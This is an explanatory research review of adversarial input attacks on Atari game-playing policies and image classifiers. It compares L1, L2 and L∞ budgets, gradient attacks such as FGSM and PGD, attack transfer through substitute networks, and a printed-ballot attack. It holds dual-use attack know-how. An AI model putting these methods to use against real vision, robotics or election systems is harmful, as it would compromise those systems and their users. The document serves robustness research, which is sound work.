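The correction can help or hurt the attacker. Mehouachi and Jabari found that an image classifier's loss tends to become convex (curving upwards) around the training pictures within a few epochs. A convex loss rises at least as much as the straight line predicts. But they looked at small perturbations, so we can infer little from their result about what happens when a pixel goes from black to white.

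Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give a case in which the gradient is of no use to an L1 attacker. They examined a classifier of handwritten digits that had learned to resist L∞ attacks of size ε. Its first layer contained threshold filters of the form

ReLU(α × (x − ε)),

which output zero until a pixel is brighter than ε. Most pixels in these pictures are black. An L∞ attacker can't push a black pixel past the threshold, but an L1 or L2 attacker can. The slope at a black pixel is zero, though, so an attack that ranks inputs by slope puts the vulnerable pixels last. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss and found that it resembled a step, flat at first and then suddenly high.

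### Many small steps

An attacker can correct for curvature by taking small steps and measuring the slopes again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard strong attack. For an L∞ limit, each step is

x ← Π(x + α × sign(g)),

where g is the gradient at the current perturbed input, α is a small step size, and Π moves the result to the nearest point within the budget around the original input. Attackers often begin from a random point inside the budget and repeat the whole procedure from several starting points.

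For five pictures from each of two datasets, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at different perturbations but very similar losses. They conjecture that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better than PGD. They also found that successful perturbations align less with the original gradient as the budget grows, and that some point against it, so one-step attacks never find them.

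Mehouachi and Jabari give another reason to distrust one-step attacks. A network trained on FGSM perturbations sometimes learns to resist FGSM but still fails against PGD, so a network that withstands FGSM may be no safer than before.

Bringing an oversized perturbation back within the limit is easy under L∞ and L2. For L∞ the attacker clips each change to ±ε, and for L2 the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation to the allowed length. For L1, the attacker subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. With an L1 limit of 0.4, for example, the attacker subtracts 0.15, so the changes (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0) become (0.35, −0.05, 0, 0).

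Croce and Hein showed that many L1 attacks then leave part of their budget unused. Suppose the first input in this example can rise by only 0.2. An attack that reduces the perturbation to fit the budget and then clips it to the brightness range ends with (0.2, −0.05, 0, 0), which uses 0.25 of the 0.4. The nearest perturbation that satisfies both limits is (0.2, −0.15, 0.05, 0), which uses all of it.

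Choosing the step is also difficult under L1. The best linear step changes only one input at a time, which Tramèr and Boneh found very inefficient. Their attack, SLIDE, changes a fixed share of the inputs at each step, by default the 1% with the largest gradients, and skips any that can't move further. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that without such a check, an attack can get stuck repeatedly trying to change a pixel that is already black or white.

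Croce and Hein's attack, ℓ1-APGD, starts by changing a fifth of the inputs at once and adjusts that share as it goes. In their tests, it lowered accuracy more than SLIDE did on 11 of 12 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, with both attacks given an L1 limit of 12 and 100 steps. One classifier labelled 19.7% of pictures correctly under SLIDE and 13.1% under ℓ1-APGD.

Even ℓ1-APGD can miss the best perturbation. When Shirian and colleagues used it on a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, it succeeded on 63.5% of pictures with no cap on the size of individual changes and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed some that worked. On another classifier, a cap of 64/255 raised success by 4 percentage points with one run per picture. With five runs, the difference fell to 2 points because the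 longer search found more of the missed perturbations.

PGD needs one backward pass per step. A 100-step attack on a policy that makes 15 decisions a second therefore needs 1,500 passes for each second of play, compared with 15 for FGSM. An emulator can pause while the attacker computes, but an attack on a moving robot has to run in real time.

### The smallest perturbation that works

FGSM and PGD look for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed budget, whereas a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) points out that one run of a minimum-norm attack yields a smallest perturbation for each picture. Researchers can use these to work out the classifier's accuracy at any budget without attacking again.

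The FMN attack works with L0, L1, L2 and L∞. It tracks the network's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. While the margin is positive, the attack has not yet succeeded, and FMN estimates how much more perturbation budget it needs by dividing the margin by the dual norm of the margin's gradient. Once it succeeds, it alternately shrinks and grows the budget by ever smaller amounts, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation.

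The same estimate works for a policy's choice between two actions. Suppose the best action leads the runner-up by 0.5, and the lead has slopes of (4, −2, 1, 1). The attacker needs an L∞ limit of about 0.5 / 8 = 0.063, an L2 limit of 0.5 / 4.69 = 0.107 or an L1 limit of 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. On the matched scale, these limits correspond to ε = 0.063, 0.053 and 0.031. The L1 attacker needs half the ε of the L∞ attacker, the same twofold advantage as in the fixed-budget example.

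The brightness range affects this calculation too. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) gives fast algorithms that find the smallest perturbation that changes a linearized classifier's label while keeping the input within this range. Earlier methods ignored the range and clipped the result afterward. The answer is exact if the classifier is linear. For a neural network, any perturbation found this way that changes the network's label gives an upper bound on the size of perturbation the network can withstand at that input.

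## What did Huang and colleagues find on Atari games?

Huang and colleagues used FGSM to attack policies for four Atari games under each of the three limits. Small perturbations cut scores sharply in every game and for every training algorithm. At the same ε, the L1 attack lowered scores the most, and it was almost as effective when the researchers computed it on a policy trained with a different algorithm from the target's.

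### What the loss rewards

Huang and colleagues note that treating the policy's top-ranked action as the correct label works the same way as an earlier technique for attacking image classifiers without knowing the image's true label.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows what the attack pushes towards. Let z_a be the score that the network gives to action a before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_a, and let a* be the top action. The loss is −log p_a*, and its gradient with respect to the input x is

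g = the sum, over all other actions a, of p_a × (∇z_a − ∇z_a*).

Each term is the direction in which action a catches up with the top action fastest, weighted by the probability the policy already gives to a. The attack therefore pushes mostly towards the policy's next-best choices. It cannot favour the action that would lose the most points.

Multiplying every slope of the loss by the same positive number leaves all three perturbations unchanged, because the L∞ attack uses only the signs of the slopes, the L2 attack only the gradient's direction, and the L1 attack only the signs and the order of steepness. When a policy gives almost all its probability to one action, the slopes are very small, but the attack still changes the input by the full amount the limit allows.

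For DQN, the scores z_a are the Q-values. Huang and colleagues applied the softmax at a temperature of 1, so they did not rescale the Q-values first. This matters in Pong, where a point is worth only 1 and the Q-values of different actions can be close together. If three actions have Q-values of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, the softmax gives them probabilities of 35%, 33% and 32%, although the DQN policy would always choose the first. The attack then pushes towards the other two about equally. At a temperature of 0.01, where the Q-values are divided by 0.01 before the softmax, the second action would get about 150 times the weight of the third, and the attack would push mostly towards the second.

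DQN chooses a single action, which hides the gradient from an attacker but doesn't make the policy safer. The five researchers make the same point about image classifiers in *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), an OpenAI post they wrote with Jack Clark. A classifier that reports only its top label still mislabels the same pictures, and an attacker can find many of them by training a second model that has a usable gradient.

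### Games, training runs and selection

The four games were Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Chopper Command the player flies a helicopter to defend a convoy of trucks from enemy aircraft. Pong has one opponent and one ball. In Seaquest the player steers a submarine, rescuing divers and shooting sharks and other submarines. In Space Invaders the player shoots at descending rows of aliens from the bottom of the screen. Huang and colleagues wanted a variety of environments, and they mention that Chopper Command and Space Invaders have multiple enemies.

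Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting weights for each of the twelve combinations of game and algorithm, 60 in total. They attacked only policies that scored within 80% of the maximum over the last ten training iterations, up to three per combination and so at most 36 in total. Some combinations had fewer than three such policies, and Seaquest with A3C had only one.

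Keeping only good policies suits the loss because the attack pushes a policy away from its top action. A badly trained policy's top action may well be a mistake, so the attack could raise its score.

The attacker computed a new perturbation for each input the policy received during a game. Because an input contains the last four frames, each frame appears in four inputs in a row, and the attacker can alter it differently each time. A ball might appear in one place in the newest frame and, one decision later, somewhere else in that same frame. *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations* argues that attacks of this kind alter the agent's internal state rather than the observations that the environment provides. An attacker who could alter each frame only as it arrived could not revise the changes already made to the previous three.

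Each reported score is an average over ten games. Its standard error is about a third of the standard deviation of single-game scores (1/√10 ≈ 0.32), so ten games are enough to detect a collapse in the score but may not be enough to distinguish two attacks of similar strength.

### Two perturbed screens from Pong

Huang and colleagues illustrate the L∞ and L1 attacks with a DQN policy that plays Pong. Their L∞ perturbation is so faint that it disappears when the screen is converted to an 8-bit image. *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning*, a survey, reproduces the pictures and reports how the policy's actions changed. The policy did nothing under the L∞ attack when it should have moved the paddle down, and it moved the paddle down under the L1 attack when it should have moved it up.

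The L1 perturbation adds a fake ball below the real one, which makes the mistake easy to understand, since moving the paddle down would be sensible if the ball were there. The L∞ image has no visible clue to why the paddle stayed still.

The attack changes the inputs with the steepest slopes. A policy that has learned to follow the ball is likely to have steep slopes at the pixels where a bright spot would lead it to move differently. Brightening those pixels produces a spot that looks like a ball to a person and affects the network as a ball would, even though the attack's formula has no term for a ball.

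A fake ball also uses very little of the total change that an L1 limit allows. The real ball measures 2 × 4 pixels on the console's screen, and shrinking the screen to 84 × 84 reduces it to about two pixels. The table shows the smallest ε at which each matched limit would allow a few values to change from black to white.

| Values changed from black to white | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one pixel in one frame) | 0.00004 | 0.006 | 1 |
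| 4 (one pixel in all four frames) | 0.00014 | 0.012 | 1 |
| 8 (two pixels in all four frames) | 0.00028 | 0.017 | 1 |

At ε = 0.001 the L1 attacker can afford a ball in all four frames more than three times over. The L2 attacker would need an ε of 0.017 to draw one at full contrast, and the L∞ attacker can't draw one at any ε that leaves the rest of the screen recognizable. (The background in Pong is not black, so a real attacker would need somewhat less than the table suggests.)

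In a 2018 TWIML podcast interview, *Adversarial Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Agents with Sandy Huang & Ian Goodfellow*, Huang described how changing a single pixel value can disrupt a policy trained to play Atari games. According to the table's first row, such a change would use about 1/28 of the L1 attacker's budget at ε = 0.001.

### Results when the attacker has the weights

Huang and colleagues first gave the attacker full access to the target network. They plotted average return against ε for each game, algorithm and norm. They summarized the curves in words and did not include a table of scores.

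In their best-known result, an L∞ attack with ε = 0.001 lowered the score by 50% or more in many cases, even though it changed no input value by more than about a quarter of a brightness level. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the study as early evidence that small input changes can greatly affect a policy.

A 50% drop in score reflects a weaker attack in Pong than in Space Invaders. A Pong policy that normally scores 20 and falls to 10 still wins 21 to 11. Random play scores about −20, so the policy has lost only a quarter of what it gained from training. In Space Invaders, scores start at zero and random play earns some points, so a policy whose score halves has lost more than half of its gain.

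Huang and colleagues report that L1 attacks, which changed a few pixels by large amounts, caused the largest drops in performance for the same ε. They state this result for the experiments as a whole and list no game or algorithm as an exception.

The norms can be ranked only while the policy still has some score left to lose. A Pong policy can't do worse than losing every game 21–0, so two attacks that both reach −21 look the same even if one is much stronger. Small values of ε are therefore the most informative for comparing norms. L1 also has an advantage at these values that the other norms lack, because even a tiny average change per value adds up to a total large enough to alter a few pixels heavily.

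Huang and colleagues ran the L2 attack in all the same conditions. They wrote that the L1 attack was the most effective but did not comment on how L2 compared with L∞. Under the linear approximation, L2 raises the loss by an amount between those for L1 and L∞, but the return need not follow the same order.

The differences they describe between games concern the training algorithm. DQN policies were generally more vulnerable than TRPO and A3C policies, and the gap was especially clear under L∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They don't list Chopper Command among these games. The OpenAI post adds that perturbations interfered with the Seaquest agent's ability to spot enemies, but it doesn't specify the norm.

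### Why DQN policies may be more fragile

All three algorithms trained the same network layout, so it can't explain why DQN did worst. Huang and colleagues don't offer an explanation. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a survey of security problems in deep reinforcement learning, repeats the finding and says one notable difference is that only the DQN policies are deterministic.

Determinism could make a small perturbation more harmful. Suppose a policy slightly prefers up to down, and an attack makes it prefer down by the same margin. A TRPO policy that would have moved up 55% of the time now does so 45% of the time, a change in one decision in ten, while a DQN policy switches from always moving up to always moving down.

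But determinism also protects DQN from perturbations that are too weak to change its ranking of the actions. If an attack cuts the probability of the best action from 90% to 60%, a TRPO policy makes more mistakes, while a DQN policy whose ranking is unchanged still chooses the same action. And if the Q-values are accurate, choosing an action with a Q-value close to the highest loses almost no return.

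Those small losses can accumulate, though, because the attack continues throughout the game. One late paddle movement in Pong makes almost no difference, since the paddle can usually catch up. If the attack delays the paddle for twenty decisions in a row, which is more than a second of play, the paddle may not have time to catch up. An attack that reliably flips close decisions could therefore greatly lower a DQN policy's score, even if no single flip matters much.

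Training might also explain some of the difference. Each TRPO and A3C policy learned from 200 million steps of play. Huang and colleagues trained DQN for two days and don't report the number of steps, so the DQN policies may have learned from fewer. A3C training also included a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out. The experiments were not designed to separate these possible causes, so they show that these DQN policies were more vulnerable to attack but not which feature of DQN was responsible.

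### Results when the attacker has a different policy

Huang and colleagues then tested how well the perturbations transfer from the attacker's policy to the target. The two policies were trained with the same algorithm in the easier test and with different algorithms, such as A3C and DQN, in the harder one.

They tested every available pair of attacker and target. When all three algorithms had three qualifying policies for a game, each algorithm gave six pairs for the easier version, and each target had six possible attackers in the harder one. Seaquest had only one qualifying A3C policy, so they could not test the easier version for that combination.

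Attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less about the target policy. They lowered scores most when computed with the target's own weights, less with another policy trained by the same algorithm, and least with a policy trained by a different algorithm. Even in the last case, they lowered scores significantly in most games, especially at larger values of ε.

Unlike L∞ and L2 attacks, L1 attacks computed on a policy from a different algorithm were nearly as effective as those computed on the target itself, for most combinations of game and algorithm. Yuan and colleagues also single out the L1 attack in their survey as successful both with and without access to the target. This transferability is arguably a stronger argument for L1 than the white-box ranking, because a real attacker is more likely to have a similar policy than an exact copy of the target.

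Even the easier version was a demanding test, because each of Huang and colleagues' policies had been trained on experience it generated itself. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), which appeared shortly before, Behzadan and Munir found that more than 70% of the perturbations computed on one DQN network also affected a second. They had trained both networks on the same stored experience of a game, so the two had more in common than Huang and colleagues' policies did. The results are also on different scales, since Behzadan and Munir counted perturbations that affected the second network and Huang and colleagues measured how far the score fell.

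Huang and colleagues describe their study as the first to attack a reinforcement learning agent with adversarial examples at test time, and Behzadan and Munir's earlier study as an attack on training. Behzadan and Munir's main attack does target training. The attacker first trains an adversarial policy that tries to lose the game, and a replica of the target for computing perturbations. While the target is still learning, the attacker alters its inputs so that it picks the actions the adversarial policy would choose. However, *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* lists both papers under test-time attacks, with and without access to the target, and describes Huang and colleagues as following the earlier report. Huang and colleagues clearly added the comparison of norms and the results for TRPO and A3C.

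### Could the fake ball explain why L1 attacks transfer?

The Pong picture suggests a reason why L1 attacks lose so little effectiveness when transferred to another policy, although Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Any policy that plays Pong well has to find the ball, whichever algorithm trained it, so a bright spot in the wrong place may mislead all such policies. A faint pattern over the whole screen doesn't look like a ball, and its effect depends on the details of one network's weights.

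The linear approximation makes the difference more precise. Suppose the attacker uses the gradient h of their own policy because they don't know the target's gradient g. The L∞ attack then raises the target's loss by about

ε × (g₁ × sign(h₁) + … + g_d × sign(h_d)) = ε‖g‖₁ × (2s − 1),

where s is the share of the target's total slope that lies at inputs where g and h have the same sign. If s is 100%, the attack keeps its full strength. At 75% it keeps half, and at 50% it has no effect. The L∞ attacker therefore needs the two networks to agree on the direction of change across most of the screen, including large areas where nothing happens.

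An L1 attack needs the two policies' gradients to agree only at the few pixels it changes, about 28 at ε = 0.001. If both policies use those pixels to detect the ball, the attack may keep most of its strength even when the gradients have little in common elsewhere. But if the attacker's policy is most sensitive to pixels that the target ignores, the attack will do almost nothing. This explanation depends on the policies sharing their most sensitive pixels, which seems plausible in Pong but is harder to judge in Seaquest or Space Invaders. In those games, a fake enemy or shot might play the part that the ball plays in Pong.

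A less interesting explanation is that the L1 attack was stronger than it needed to be. If it raises the loss by several times as much as is needed to make a policy lose the game, it can weaken considerably in transfer and still make the policy lose. The scores would then be nearly the same with and without access to the target policy, even though the L1 perturbation had transferred no better than the others.

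Behzadan and Munir's experiment gives the fake-ball explanation little support. They used both FGSM and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few inputs chosen for their influence on the output. More than 70% of the perturbations from each method affected the second network, so changing a few influential pixels did not clearly transfer better than changing all of them. However, their two networks had learned from the same data, which may have made even FGSM's faint patterns transfer well.

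A direct test would be to draw a ball-sized spot, without using any gradient, where a real ball would require a different move. The resulting drop in score could then be compared with the drop from changing the same number of pixels scattered at random. If the spot lowered the scores of DQN, TRPO and A3C policies and the scattered pixels did not, the likely reason would be that all three types of policy rely on the ball.

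## Was the comparison between the norms a fair one?

Huang and colleagues found that L1 attacks did the most damage at the same ε. That result depends on how they matched the three budgets, and their method favours L1. If the attacks had equal L2 length or were equally visible, L1 attacks might not do the most damage.

### The head start for L1

The matched L1 limit allows every perturbation that the L2 and L∞ limits allow, so a perfect attacker always does at least as well under L1 as under either of the others. This holds for any policy in any game, so we can learn little about neural networks from the ranking alone.

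The attacks on the Atari policies were one-step approximations, though, and these are least reliable for the large changes that L1 makes, so L1 could have lost the comparison. Tramèr and Boneh, for example, trained a classifier of handwritten digits against gradient-based attacks under all three norms. It seemed to resist the L1 and L2 attacks, but attacks that use no gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. A one-step L1 attack on a network like that might have looked weak even though a better L1 attack was available. On the Atari policies, the gradients were evidently a good enough guide even for changing a pixel from black to white.

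The size of the gap is also a real finding, because a large gap suggests that a few pixels matter far more to the policy than the rest.

### The same ε, measured in other ways

The table gives several measures of each of the three perturbations at ε = 0.001. The L2 row assumes that the policy's slopes follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the L1 row assumes that each changed value moves across the full range.

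| Attack | Values changed | Largest change | L2 length | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 28,224 | 0.001 | 0.168 | 28.2 |
| L2 | 28,224 | about 0.004 | 0.168 | about 22.5 |
| L1 | about 28 | 1 | 5.3 | 28.2 |

The L1 perturbation is about 32 times as long as the other two. In general, an L1 attacker who moves εd values by 1 produces a perturbation of length √(εd), which is 1/√ε times the matched L2 limit, regardless of input size.

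An L∞ attacker would need ε = 0.032 to match the Euclidean length of the L1 attacker's perturbation at ε = 0.001. That would change every pixel value by about eight brightness levels. L∞ attacks halved many scores at ε = 0.001, so one 32 times as large might well do at least as much damage as the L1 attack.

We can also shrink the L1 attack to a length of 0.168, which reduces each of its 28 changes to 0.032. If the slopes follow a bell curve, its predicted rise in the loss falls from 4.5 times to about one seventh of the L∞ attack's. To raise the loss more than the L∞ attack at this length, the 28 steepest slopes would have to average more than 32 times the mean slope. Under the linear approximation, the L2 attack raises the loss most for a given length, and the L∞ attack raises it most for a given largest change.

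When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked ten image classifiers, the choice of limit also changed which attack seemed more effective. L∞ attacks seemed more effective when the researchers capped the largest change at ε, and attacks designed for L2 seemed more effective when they capped the perturbation's length at ε√d.

L1 attacks can also be the weakest of the three. For images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, Tramèr and Boneh used limits of 0.3 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1. Matching the other two to the L∞ limit would have given 8.4 for L2 and 235 for L1. Under the limits they chose, a classifier with no special training labelled none of the digits correctly under L∞ attacks, 8.5% under L2 attacks and 12.4% under L1 attacks. Matched limits guarantee the opposite order for ideal attackers, with L1 at least as strong as L2, and L2 at least as strong as L∞.

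### Do matched budgets add equal noise?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defend the matched scaling because it keeps the typical change per value the same for images of any size, which helps when comparing networks with different numbers of inputs. They also argue that it preserves the signal-to-noise ratio, ‖x‖₂ / ‖η‖₂, the length of the input divided by the length of the perturbation. They chose this ratio because it corresponds to a ratio of physical power, which they think the eye is sensitive to.

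The second argument works for L∞ and L2, whose matched perturbations are equally long. It would work for L1 too if the attacker spread the budget evenly, but if we ignore the brightness range, the best L1 step adds the whole budget, εd, to a single value. This perturbation has a length of εd, which is √d times the L2 limit. The proof by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues mistakenly gives it the same length as the other two.

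The limited brightness range of an Atari screen makes the discrepancy smaller, but it is still large. If the input has a root-mean-square brightness of 0.4, its length is about 67. At ε = 0.001, the signal-to-noise ratio is then 400 for the L∞ and L2 attacks and about 13 for the L1 attack.

To keep the ratio at 400 or above for every L1 perturbation, the L1 limit would have to fall from 28.2 to 0.168. The attacker could then change one value by 43 brightness levels, but no others. This attack would beat the L∞ attack only if the steepest slope were more than 168 times the mean slope.

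### Who could change an input by 0.001?

If a pixel's original value is exactly at an 8-bit brightness level, rounding to 8 bits removes any change smaller than half a level, or 0.00196. At ε = 0.001, this removes the whole L∞ perturbation. If the loss gradients are normally distributed, about 5% of the L2 attack's changes are large enough to remain, and rounding turns each into a change of one full level. Together, these produce a little under half of the rise in the loss predicted without rounding. Rounding doesn't alter changes from black to white, so the L1 attack loses almost none of its effect.

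Rounding was also part of the original case for L∞. According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Goodfellow and colleagues chose the norm because digital sensors can't register changes below a certain size. The paper calls this choice "reasonable but arbitrary", because people notice how many pixels change as well as the size of the largest change.

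An L∞ attacker at ε = 0.001 needs access to the network's unrounded input. An attacker with that access could probably replace the whole input or overwrite the policy's chosen action, so the result is better evidence of how sensitive the policies are than of what a realistic attacker could do.

An attacker who can alter only the screen image has to change each pixel by whole brightness levels. Resizing the screen to 84 × 84 blends nearly five screen pixels into each input value, so changing one of those pixels by one level would shift the input value by about 0.0008. But that shift reaches the network only if the program doesn't round again after resizing.

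An attacker in front of a camera has even less control over individual values. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) studied a comparable case in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*. Their attacker has taken over a ballot printer and knows the weights of the network that reads the ballots. The printer adds faint noise to an empty bubble so that the network reads it as filled. The researchers tested six attacks on four classifiers, and printed and scanned 144,000 altered images. L2 and L∞ attacks were the most effective on the digital images. After printing and scanning, the most effective attack was L1 or L2, depending on the classifier.

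This is probably because printing and scanning blur or overwhelm very faint changes, much as rounding does. The results are for classifiers of single images, not policies, but they show that the best norm can depend on where the attacker gains access.

### Do the norms measure what people notice?

At ε = 0.001, the L∞ change is invisible, but the L1 change can be seen as 28 white pixels on a dark screen. This fits Huang and colleagues' advice to use L1 only where the changes need not be hidden. At larger budgets, the norm is a poor predictor of whether a change is visible.

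Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people to label small pictures. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures altered to fool only a neural network, and a third saw pictures altered by a similar amount, but in a way meant to fool people as well. The table gives the share of pictures that each group labelled correctly.

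| Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4–5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞: 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A small norm therefore doesn't guarantee that two pictures look alike, and they can look alike even when the norm of their difference is large. Sharif and colleagues cite slightly shifted or rotated CIFAR-10 pictures that still look much the same, although at least 3,010 of their 3,072 values have changed.

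The L2 and L∞ limits in the table are almost matched, since an L∞ limit of 0.1 corresponds to an L2 limit of 5.5. Yet the attacks meant only for the network lowered people's accuracy by 12 percentage points under L∞ and 4 under L2, and the L2 drop was not statistically significant. The study is limited evidence about stealth because it tested whether people could still recognize the object, which they may do even when they can see that someone has tampered with the picture. It also did not test L1.

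Later work mostly supports the criticism. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected human ratings of attacked images in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* and concluded that Lp norms do not correlate with human judgement. Attacks with the same L∞ limit can also differ greatly in visibility. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a small study in which ten people each saw 40 attacked pictures, ten from each of four attacks with the same L∞ limit. They were asked to pick the 20 that looked most altered, and they chose 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% of those from two others.

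Huang and colleagues' L1 attack produces visible spots partly because their algorithm doesn't try to spread the changes out. When Shirian and colleagues capped each change in an L1 attack on photographs at 4/255, the attack kept 95% of its success and its median distortion fell by 68%. They measured distortion with LPIPS, which compares how two images activate a neural network. An L1 attacker who wants to stay hidden may therefore be able to spread the changes out and still succeed, at least against ordinary image classifiers.

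LPIPS tracks human judgement better than L2 length does, but *R-LPIPS* (2023) shows that an attacker can make the LPIPS distance between an image and an altered copy large without changing any value by more than 0.05.

### When the right answer changes too

A perturbation can be large enough to change which answer is correct. Goodfellow (2018) uses this in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* to argue for L∞. He looked for pairs of handwritten digits from different classes that are close together in each norm. One 7 and one 9 differ by 19.9 in L1, 3.21 in L2 and 0.996 in L∞.

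On the matched scale, turning that 7 into that 9 takes an ε of 0.025 under L1, 0.115 under L2 and 0.996 under L∞. A network that classified the changed image as a 9 would be correct. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1 can do better than L∞ in other examples.

If the fake ball in Pong would also mislead a person, the policy's mistake is weaker evidence of a flaw in neural networks. A person would probably notice that there were two balls, but might still guess wrong about which to follow. Huang and colleagues did not test people on the altered screens, so we can't tell from their scores which of the network's mistakes a person would also make.

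### Other ways to match the attacks

One alternative is to make the attacks equally visible. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, did this for L∞, L2 and three attacks that use other kinds of change, such as recolouring. They showed people an original photograph and an attacked copy for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the two were the same. They used the share of "different" answers as the measure of an attack's visibility. They then ran each attack on a classifier trained to resist it. L2 was the strongest of the five relative to its visibility, but they did not include L1.

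A similar study of policies would need video, because a faint pattern that changes between frames may flicker. It would also make sense only where someone is watching the policy's input.

If software monitors the screen for attacks, researchers could scale the attacks so that a detector catches each type equally often. The result would depend on the detector. One that compares each pixel with its neighbours would easily find isolated white dots but could miss a change of 0.001 everywhere. One that checks for unusual patterns across the whole screen might have more trouble with a well-placed fake ball.

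Researchers could also look for the smallest change that makes the policy choose a different action, using a method such as the one Pintor and colleagues designed for classifiers. This avoids choosing a budget in advance, but the sizes for the three norms are still in different units. In the example of a policy whose best action leads by 0.5, with slopes of (4, −2, 1, 1), the L1 attacker needs half the ε of the L∞ attacker on the matched scale. But the L∞ and L1 perturbations have the same L2 length, 0.125, and the L2 perturbation is the shortest at 0.107.

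A different action may not lower the policy's return, so researchers would still have to run the policy through whole games to compare the harm. They would also have to record the return together with each perturbation's largest change, L2 length and total change.

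## What have later attacks on game-playing policies shown?

Huang and colleagues tested three norms on the same policies in 2017, and few researchers have repeated the comparison. Later studies usually fixed one kind of budget and varied something else, such as the number of pixels or frames attacked. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2021. They used small networks trained with DQN and similar algorithms, so they are outdated as evidence about today's agents.

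### FGSM and random noise in Pong

Working at the same time as Huang and colleagues, Kos and Song (2017) tested in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* whether faint changes to the whole screen do harm in themselves or only when they follow the gradient. They attacked an A3C policy that played Pong from 42 × 42 grey values (1,764 in total). They used FGSM at ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.005 and, separately, random noise that brightened each value by an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to β.

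Noise had little effect at β = 0.02 but severely lowered the score at β = 0.05. FGSM succeeded at much lower levels, and Kos and Song described its advantage as an order of magnitude or more. The linear approximation predicts an advantage of about this size. If the slopes follow a bell curve, FGSM raises the loss about 58 times as much as this kind of noise typically changes it at the same limit. Noise at β = 0.05 should then be roughly as strong as FGSM at ε = 0.0009.

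The result shows how much an L∞ attacker depends on knowing the signs of the slopes. It isn't evidence for one norm over another, because both perturbations change nearly every value.

Kos and Song also mapped how the policy's choice of action changes around a single frame. One axis followed the FGSM perturbation, and the other followed a random direction perpendicular to it. The corners of the map were at an L2 distance of about 0.11 from the frame, less than three times the length of an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.001. Even this small region contained patches of different actions, and the patches remained after the researchers merged actions that move the paddle identically. Some of the patchiness may be due to chance, because A3C samples its actions and each point on the map shows the most common of only seven samples. Two actions with similar probabilities would therefore alternate at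 random.

### L∞ and L2 attacks through substitute networks

Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran both L∞ and L2 attacks on the same agents. They trained the agents with DQN and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a successor to TRPO) on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Their attacker can alter the frames that reach the agent but can't play the game, so it can't train an agent of its own. It can only eavesdrop and train a substitute network on what it observes.

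The researchers tried three substitutes. An "imitator" learns from the frames and the agent's actions to predict the next action, an "assessor" learns from the frames and rewards to predict the return, and a "psychic" learns from the frames alone to predict the next frame. As a benchmark, they also computed attacks on a second agent trained on the game itself.

The imitator's perturbations did about as much damage as the benchmark's in all four games. The assessor's generally needed a larger ε to do the same damage, and the psychic's were weaker still, except in Breakout. Inkawhich and colleagues plotted the average return over ten episodes against ε, separately for L∞ and L2, but drew the same conclusions from both and did not say which norm did more damage.

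Their pictures of attacked Pong screens use an L∞ limit of 0.03 and an L2 limit of 2.4. The L2 limit that matches an L∞ limit of 0.03 is 0.03 × 168 = 5.0, about twice the one they used. If the gradient's values follow a normal distribution, the L2 perturbation raises the loss only 60% as much as the L∞ perturbation. The L2 perturbation would raise the loss more only if the gradient's effective number of inputs were below (2.4 / 0.03)² = 6,400, or 23% of the total.

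Before running these attacks, Inkawhich and colleagues found that a little uniform random noise significantly hurt ordinary agents. They attribute this to the training data, since Atari screens contain no noise or changes in lighting and agents never learn to ignore them. They therefore trained all their target agents with random noise, to ensure that any remaining damage came from the attack's direction. Such training probably protects better against faint changes across the whole screen than against one pixel turning white, so it might have widened L1's lead if they had tested an L1 attack.

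They also tried an iterative attack, which takes several small steps and carries over momentum from earlier gradients. It did surprisingly poorly compared with the one-step attack. They attribute this to the many steps tailoring the perturbation to the substitute, whose loss differs from the target's. A one-step attack may therefore be no worse than an iterative one in transfer, but it is weaker when the attacker has the target's weights.

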